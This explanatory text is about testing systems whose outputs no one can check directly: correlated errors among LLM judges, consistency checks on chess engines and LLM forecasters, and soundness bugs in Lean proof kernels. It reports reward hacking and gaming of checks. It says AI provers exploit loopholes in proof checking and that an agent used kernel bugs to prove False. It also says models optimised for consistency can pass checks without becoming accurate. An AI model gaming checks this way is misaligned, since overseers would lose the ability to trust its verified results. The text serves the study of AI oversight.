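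Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, in effect measured s, because they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They used published answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. Models that chose among the three wrong options at random would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. For 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choices. A model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

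More accurate models matched each other more often. On the four-option questions, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 percentage points more often than an average pair. Sharing a developer added 2.2 points. In the larger set of models, higher accuracy added about 5 points, sharing a developer added 6.6, and sharing a basic architecture added 7.6.

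*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that reflects both how often models are wrong together and how often their wrong answers match:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, calculated from the probability that each model gives to each option. The expected agreement, c_exp, is the agreement between two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. In the invented example, if each question has ten wrong options and the models are fully confident, c_exp is 0.81 + 0.01/10 = 0.811. The independent pair has the same observed agreement, so it scores 0. The pair with shared errors scores (0.88 − 0.811) / 0.189, or 0.37.

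Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Groups of more accurate models had higher scores, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The study found the trend across different models and didn't track individual models as their developers improved them.

Shared errors also distort results when one model serves as the oracle for another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. In one example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B to be right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

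Language models also make correlated errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from other research.

### Hard questions and similar models

Both 2025 studies used baselines that treat every question as equally hard. But models can fail on the same questions just because some questions are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's analysis of programs.

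Nikhil Garg, who co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues, later reexamined both results with Nathanael Jo and Manish Raghavan. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) adds difficulty to the baseline:

P(model j is right on question i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the ability of model j, and dᵢ is higher for easier questions. The factor aᵢ reflects how well question i separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. With this baseline, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

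However, a question's difficulty can be estimated here only from the models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the calculation counts the affected questions as hard, which hides the similarity. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which showed almost no excess agreement when analysed alone but appeared correlated when the analysis also included other developers' models.

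Jo and colleagues conclude that the four-option data can't settle whether the models are unusually alike. In the larger collection, models grouped by developer and model family, and their skills in different subjects didn't explain the grouping. The researchers take this as evidence of real similarity.

The number of errors a comparison misses depends only on e, j and s, so this dispute does not change it, but it does affect the remedy. Adding another developer's model is unlikely to help if a question is hard for every model, but a model with different training might not make the errors that came from the other models' training.

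### Frontier models as judges

Frontier models, the most capable ones available, still share many of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two replies to 400 prompts. Each was right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

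If two judges each have an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on about 4.8% of prompts. Because there are only two possible choices, the judges always agree when both are wrong. By the formulas above, comparing them would expose only about 40% of either judge's errors. About 5% of their agreed choices would be wrong, a modest improvement on 8% for one judge alone.

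Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each prompt was for a group of weaker models, and the correlation among frontier models hardly changed. However, some prompts may be hard for strong models in particular. Wrong reference answers could also explain part of the correlation, because when several models correctly rejected a wrong reference, the study would count this as a shared error. Hossain and colleagues deliberately altered up to 10% of the reference answers, and their estimate for weaker judges changed little. But wrong references would matter more for frontier models, which make few errors of their own.

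Adding more models soon stops helping. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. For the three frontier judges, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4. As n grows, the figure approaches 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391, which sets a ceiling of about 2.6 votes however many similar models a tester adds. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 models were still worth only about two.

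A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, however, at least one model was right, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. A tester who investigated every disagreement would therefore catch errors that a vote would miss, but would have to check many more questions.

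### What makes models differ

Evidence is mixed on whether using models from different developers reduces shared errors. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between models of different sizes from one family, and 0.47 between models from different families. Hossain and colleagues found hardly any benefit among frontier models, with a correlation of 0.42 across developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Ron and colleagues had coding agents write the Launch Interceptor program and found that failures were still shared across developers.

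Changing the training method has so far had little effect on the correlation between models. Hossain and colleagues further trained three small models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and gave each two styles of prompt. The correlation among the resulting six judges fell from 0.174 to 0.153. Goel and colleagues found signs that changing the architecture may not be enough either. None of these studies changed only the original training data, so they don't show how much shared data contributes to the correlation.

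Pairing strong models with weak ones reduces the correlation between their errors far more. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight models. But the weaker models were right only 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the six frontier models in the study. At those rates, adding a weak judge would expose about 57% of a frontier judge's errors, while adding a second frontier judge would expose about half. The mixed pair would disagree on about 35% of prompts, and two frontier judges on about 11%. Most of the mixed pair's disagreements would come from the weaker judge's mistakes.

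A tester can instead measure how improbable one model's answer is according to another model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found this measure useful for flagging likely errors, but its usefulness depends on the second model being a better guide to the right answer. For one pair of models whose accuracies were only a percentage point apart, the main version of the measure did worse than chance.

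Testers may be able to choose dissimilar models before comparing their answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies from 38 models to open-ended prompts. They measured the similarity of two models by how much space a compression program saved when it stored their replies together, after allowing for how often each character occurred. Less similar pairs shared fewer wrong answers on ten separate tests. The average score for shared errors, adjusted for chance, fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. The chance adjustment accounts for tempting wrong answers but not for differences in question difficulty, which could explain part of the remaining overlap.

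The type of question can matter more than the choice of models. Liu had four models from different developers answer questions from several tests:

| Test | All four gave the same wrong answer | Unanimous answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge, multiple choice) | 14.3% | 70.2% |

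Wrong answers to an open mathematics question can be almost any number or expression, so they seldom match. Multiple-choice questions have fewer possible wrong answers. The results for GPQA and MMLU-Pro may not apply to the models in normal use, because the most common answer was right on only 37% of GPQA questions and 46% of MMLU-Pro questions, which is unusually low for models this capable.

On some GPQA questions, all four models gave the same wrong answer because they followed the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use when the question required a different one. A fifth model that followed the same convention would not have exposed the mistake.

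## Consistency checks on superhuman chess engines

The science questions that fooled all four language models had known answers, so people could see that the models were wrong. When a chess engine plays better than any human, testers can watch it win but can't tell whether its evaluation of a single position is right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, by Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr, applies metamorphic relations to this problem. Nobody knows the true value of each position, but the rules of chess determine how the values of some positions must be related.

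### Four relations that follow from the rules

Most of the tests used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Leela gives each position a score from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Its scores should satisfy four relations:

- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't affect who is winning. The turn passes to the opponent, so the score must change sign and keep its size.
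- Rotation or reflection: the direction of a chessboard matters only because pawns move forwards and because castling requires the king and a rook to be on their original squares. Without pawns or castling, turning or reflecting the board must leave the score unchanged.
- Swapped colours: if White and Black exchange positions and the turn passes as well, the player to move faces the same situation as before, so the score must stay the same. This works for any position, including those with pawns.
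- Recommended move: Leela scores a position by the best move it can find there. Playing that move must therefore change the sign of the score and nothing else.

The recommended-move relation is only approximate, because the score estimates the result of an unfinished game. If a player has a score of 0.4 and wins 60 half-moves later (a half-move is one player's turn), the score has to rise by 0.6, or 0.01 per half-move on average, even if neither the player nor the engine makes a mistake. Such changes are on the order of 1/N, where N is the number of half-moves left, and Fluri and colleagues don't count them as failures.

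### Rare but serious errors in Leela

Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games for three of the relations. Rotation and reflection require positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 at random, each with eight pieces. They turned or reflected each board in seven ways and recorded the largest difference in score. Leela searched 400 nodes (positions) before giving each score, which they regard as enough for superhuman play.

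| Relation | Positions | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | Scores differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | less than 0.01% |

A difference of 0.05 is minor, and with 20 half-moves left the recommended-move relation would allow about that much. A difference of more than 0.5 is serious because two equivalent positions have the same true value, so at least one of the scores must be wrong by more than 0.25. Differences this large occurred in about 180 of the generated positions. The rotation figures are the highest partly because they use the worst of several comparisons for each position.

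In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. The move was a blunder that allowed White to checkmate.

Leela was more consistent when it searched further. Increasing the search from 400 to 3,200 nodes reduced the rate of violations of the recommended-move relation from 19.5% to 6.5% at the 0.05 threshold and from 0.2% to 0.03% at the 0.25 threshold.

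Random sampling finds such rare errors slowly, so Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic search. It starts with 1,000 random positions and keeps those whose scores change most when the board is rotated 180 degrees. It then combines and alters them, for example by swapping pieces between two boards, and repeats this for up to 20 generations. The table compares the two methods on 50,000 positions each, with Leela searching 1,600 nodes.

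| Method | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 15.0% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic search (three runs) | 8.5–8.9% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.08–0.2% |

The paper's headline figure of up to nine times more failures comes from comparing the 0.09% of the first run with 0.01% for random sampling. The genetic search found fewer small differences because it targeted large ones. Like DeepXplore's images, its results don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

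Stockfish, an engine with a different kind of search, also violated all four relations. Fluri and colleagues tested it with a neural network and with an older scoring formula that experts had written by hand. The older version needed about 50 times as many nodes to play as well as Leela, and with that much search it was more consistent than Leela. With the same amount of search as Leela, it was no longer more consistent, which they take as slight evidence that consistency depends more on the amount of search than on the scoring.

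The same paper also tested language models on forecasting and bail decisions. GPT-4's forecasts strongly violated Bayes' rule on 58.8% of question sets. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the suspect's criminal record was worse.

### Why Stockfish scores mirror images differently

A violation proves that a score is wrong, but the cause may not be a programming mistake. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in Stockfish by repeating a study in which Méndez and colleagues had found many violations and treated them as likely faults. The earlier study had let Stockfish look only ten half-moves ahead, which four titled players told Martin and colleagues in interviews was too shallow for any purpose.

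Searching deeper didn't reduce violations overall on the original test positions, many of which were random or artificial, but it did help on positions from real games. On 21,000 real-game positions searched to a depth of 20 half-moves, reflecting the board caused violations in 3.4% of cases, averaged over a range of tolerances. The rate was close to zero once the tolerance exceeded 30 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value). Martin and colleagues also ran much deeper searches on 200 realistic positions, and in each case the violations stopped beyond some depth.

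In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish put White ahead by 0.66 pawns at a search depth of 20. With the colours swapped, it put Black ahead by 2.17 pawns. At depths of 25 and above, the two scores agreed within the tolerance.

Much of the inconsistency came from the order in which Stockfish examines moves. To save time, it skips lines of play that can't improve on what it has already found, so a different order can change what it skips. Reflecting the board changes the order. Martin and colleagues modified Stockfish to examine corresponding moves in the same order on both boards. At a depth of 10, this eliminated about 95% of the differences on random positions and about two-thirds on real ones. At a depth of 20, it completely eliminated only 10% on random positions and 5% on real ones, although about half of the differences became negligible. Many of the largest differences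 arose because Stockfish had found a forced checkmate on one board and missed it on the other.

Martin and colleagues call this behaviour "a feature, not a bug". They could have patched Stockfish to remove the effect of move order, but the patch would slow the engine without making it play better. They found only one short online discussion of the original study among Stockfish's developers. Fluri and colleagues report no repair to Leela.

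Leaving Stockfish unchanged is sensible for a developer who wants to win games. The violations are still real failures, because two different scores for equivalent positions can't both be right. The code isn't at fault, since the developers deliberately gave up some accuracy for speed, but a user who relies on one shallow search can get a badly wrong score. Agreement at greater depth doesn't prove the scores are correct. Move order in Stockfish doesn't explain Leela's violations, because Leela uses a different search and learned its scoring from games.

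### Deciding which score is wrong

When two compilers disagreed, a person could usually work out the right output of a short test program by hand. Some chess failures are just as easy to check, and anyone can confirm that the rook move was a blunder by playing out the checkmate. Simple endgames can be checked against tablebases, which store the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, but the boards in the Leela tests had eight, one piece too many. For most positions, a tester has to rely on a deeper search or another engine, which may give a better estimate but isn't an oracle. If the engine being tested is already the strongest available and is searching as deeply as is practical, the tester has nothing better to consult.

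Testers could reduce a failing position as they reduce a failing C program, by removing pieces as long as the violation remains. This would be safer than shortening C code, because the colour-swap relation holds for every legal position. A simpler board would make the error easier to see but wouldn't necessarily explain its cause, which may be spread over thousands of searched positions or lie in a network's weights. Martin and colleagues could explain Stockfish's behaviour only because they could read and modify its code.

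Language models are much weaker at chess than engines, so an engine can act as the reference when testing them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of equivalent positions and asked for scores in centipawns. They kept only pairs that Stockfish scored almost equally. When they rotated pawnless boards by 180 degrees, each model's two scores were within 300 centipawns of each other (roughly the value of a bishop) in at most 10.6% of the 500 pairs.

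These failures were easier to understand than Leela's. The models declined to score 1,367 of the rotated positions, and 818 of those answers included the claim that one side had more than one king. Every position had exactly one king of each colour, so the models had misread the standard text notation that describes the board. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the models read the notation than of their chess judgement. Step-by-step reasoning might have helped, but five of the six models ran without it.

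The study also shows that averages can mislead. GPT-5.1 had the largest average difference on rotated boards, but this was because it gave ordinary scores to both boards in 366 of the 500 pairs, while DeepSeek Chat did so in only 32. The average left out DeepSeek Chat's other failures, so DeepSeek Chat looked more consistent than GPT-5.1 even though it passed on fewer pairs.

### Optimising a model to pass the check

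Developers fix a compiler by correcting the code that produced the wrong output. With an AI model, they can also train the model to satisfy the relation, but it may then learn to give matching answers without giving more accurate ones.

In Fluri and colleagues' forecasting tests, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1. As a simple substitute for training, they instructed GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together.

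| Check | Strong violations before | Strong violations after |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| The same question reworded | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction helped only with the check it was designed for. The two increases may be due to chance, since the rewording test had only 104 questions and the Bayes' rule test had only 51 question sets.

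Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, went further, with ten checks and a common measure of how serious a violation is. They treat the forecasts as prices in a betting market and calculate the profit that a bettor could guarantee whatever happens. If a model gives an event a probability of p and its opposite a probability of q, the guaranteed profit is

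V = −2 · log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

V is zero when p + q = 1. For forecasts of 50% and 60%, V is about 0.01. For 89% and 1%, it is about 0.06, although both pairs have sums that differ from 100% by ten points. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability is a large change in the odds.

Such checks are attractive because a tester can run them before anyone knows what will happen. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. To test whether consistency predicts accuracy, they used other questions whose answers were already known. Across the models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation between total violations and forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The correlations for individual checks varied much more. A check on conditional probabilities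 reached 0.92 on one set of questions, while the check on opposites had a correlation of −0.36 on another. Part of the overall correlation arises because better models tend to be more accurate and more consistent.

Paleka and colleagues then used the checks to correct GPT-4o mini's forecasts. Their program sends the model several related questions and replaces its answers with the consistent set the bettor would choose. For example, it would change 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite to about 45% and 55%. The corrected forecasts did better on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

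They warn that training on consistency could go wrong in the same way. A model that answers 50% to every question passes three of the ten checks but is useless as a forecaster. As a defence, they suggest having a second AI system choose the checks that the model is most likely to fail. None of these experiments changed a model's weights, so they are only indirect evidence about training. But retraining image classifiers on one kind of failure had a similar limitation.

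Consistency checks miss many errors even when the model has not been trained to pass them. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) altered financial questions with known answers in ten ways and tested models from two frontier families. They found that 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. In more than three-quarters of those cases, the model always gave the same wrong answer. Rewarding a model for consistency would probably make more of its errors consistent, and no check based on agreement can find those.

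### Proof checkers for AI-written mathematics

Mathematics is an exception among tasks that exceed human judgement, because a program can check an entire answer. In Lean, a language for writing proofs as code, a relatively small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean can therefore confirm an AI-written proof that few people could follow.

The kernel is an oracle for the proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. This is much less work than checking the proof, since the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof because of a shortcut in a definition. Checking the statement matters more when AI provers are being trained, because, as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*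 (2026) warns, they will exploit any loophole in the checking that increases their reward.

Kernels can also have bugs. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a soundness bug lets someone produce an accepted proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition. According to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one such bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, on 28 July 2026, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) fixed another, found by Ramana Kumar. Before the fix, the kernel accepted an AI-generated "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers.

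The usual protection is a differential test. A Lean tool called comparator checks that an untrusted proof proves a trusted statement. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, it can also run the proof through nanoda, a separately written kernel, so both kernels would have to accept a false proof for it to pass.

The false proof in July did get past both the official Lean kernel and an older version of nanoda. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) attributes this to "shared architectural blind spots", but the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes two unrelated bugs. The official kernel left out a check on a certain kind of nested definition. Nanoda made that check but failed to verify a name in another part of the proof. The proof put an expression that the old nanoda would accept where the official kernel didn't check. Nanoda's developers had fixed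 their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

This weakness remains even if the kernels fail independently, because a person or AI system looking for a false proof doesn't choose proofs at random. They can find one bug in each kernel and write a proof that uses both. A second kernel still makes this harder, and fixing either bug is enough to block the proof.

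The Lean Kernel Arena compares checkers on the same set of proofs. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of one another, in languages from Rust to COBOL. Each had to reject 97 invalid proofs and accept 150 valid ones. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six. The official kernel made no mistakes, but a perfect score is weak evidence that a checker has no undiscovered bugs, because the tests are public and developers can correct a checker until it passes them.

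Another 30 tests have no expected result. They cover unusual cases where a checker may either accept or reject, and the entries often disagree on them. As with undefined behaviour in C, a disagreement doesn't show that any checker is wrong.

Some of the checkers are also less independent than they look. Lean4lean, for example, is written in a different language from the official kernel but follows its design closely. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, it probably shares some of the kernel's bugs, and it did share the one from July. A more independent second check needn't be slow. The fastest entry checked Lean's main mathematics library in about a minute of processor time, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel.

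AI systems now also search for soundness bugs in proof assistants. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three soundness problems that OpenAI had found through adversarial testing with AI. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove False in two different ways. A proof of False is clearly wrong, whereas two conflicting chess scores don't show which score is wrong.
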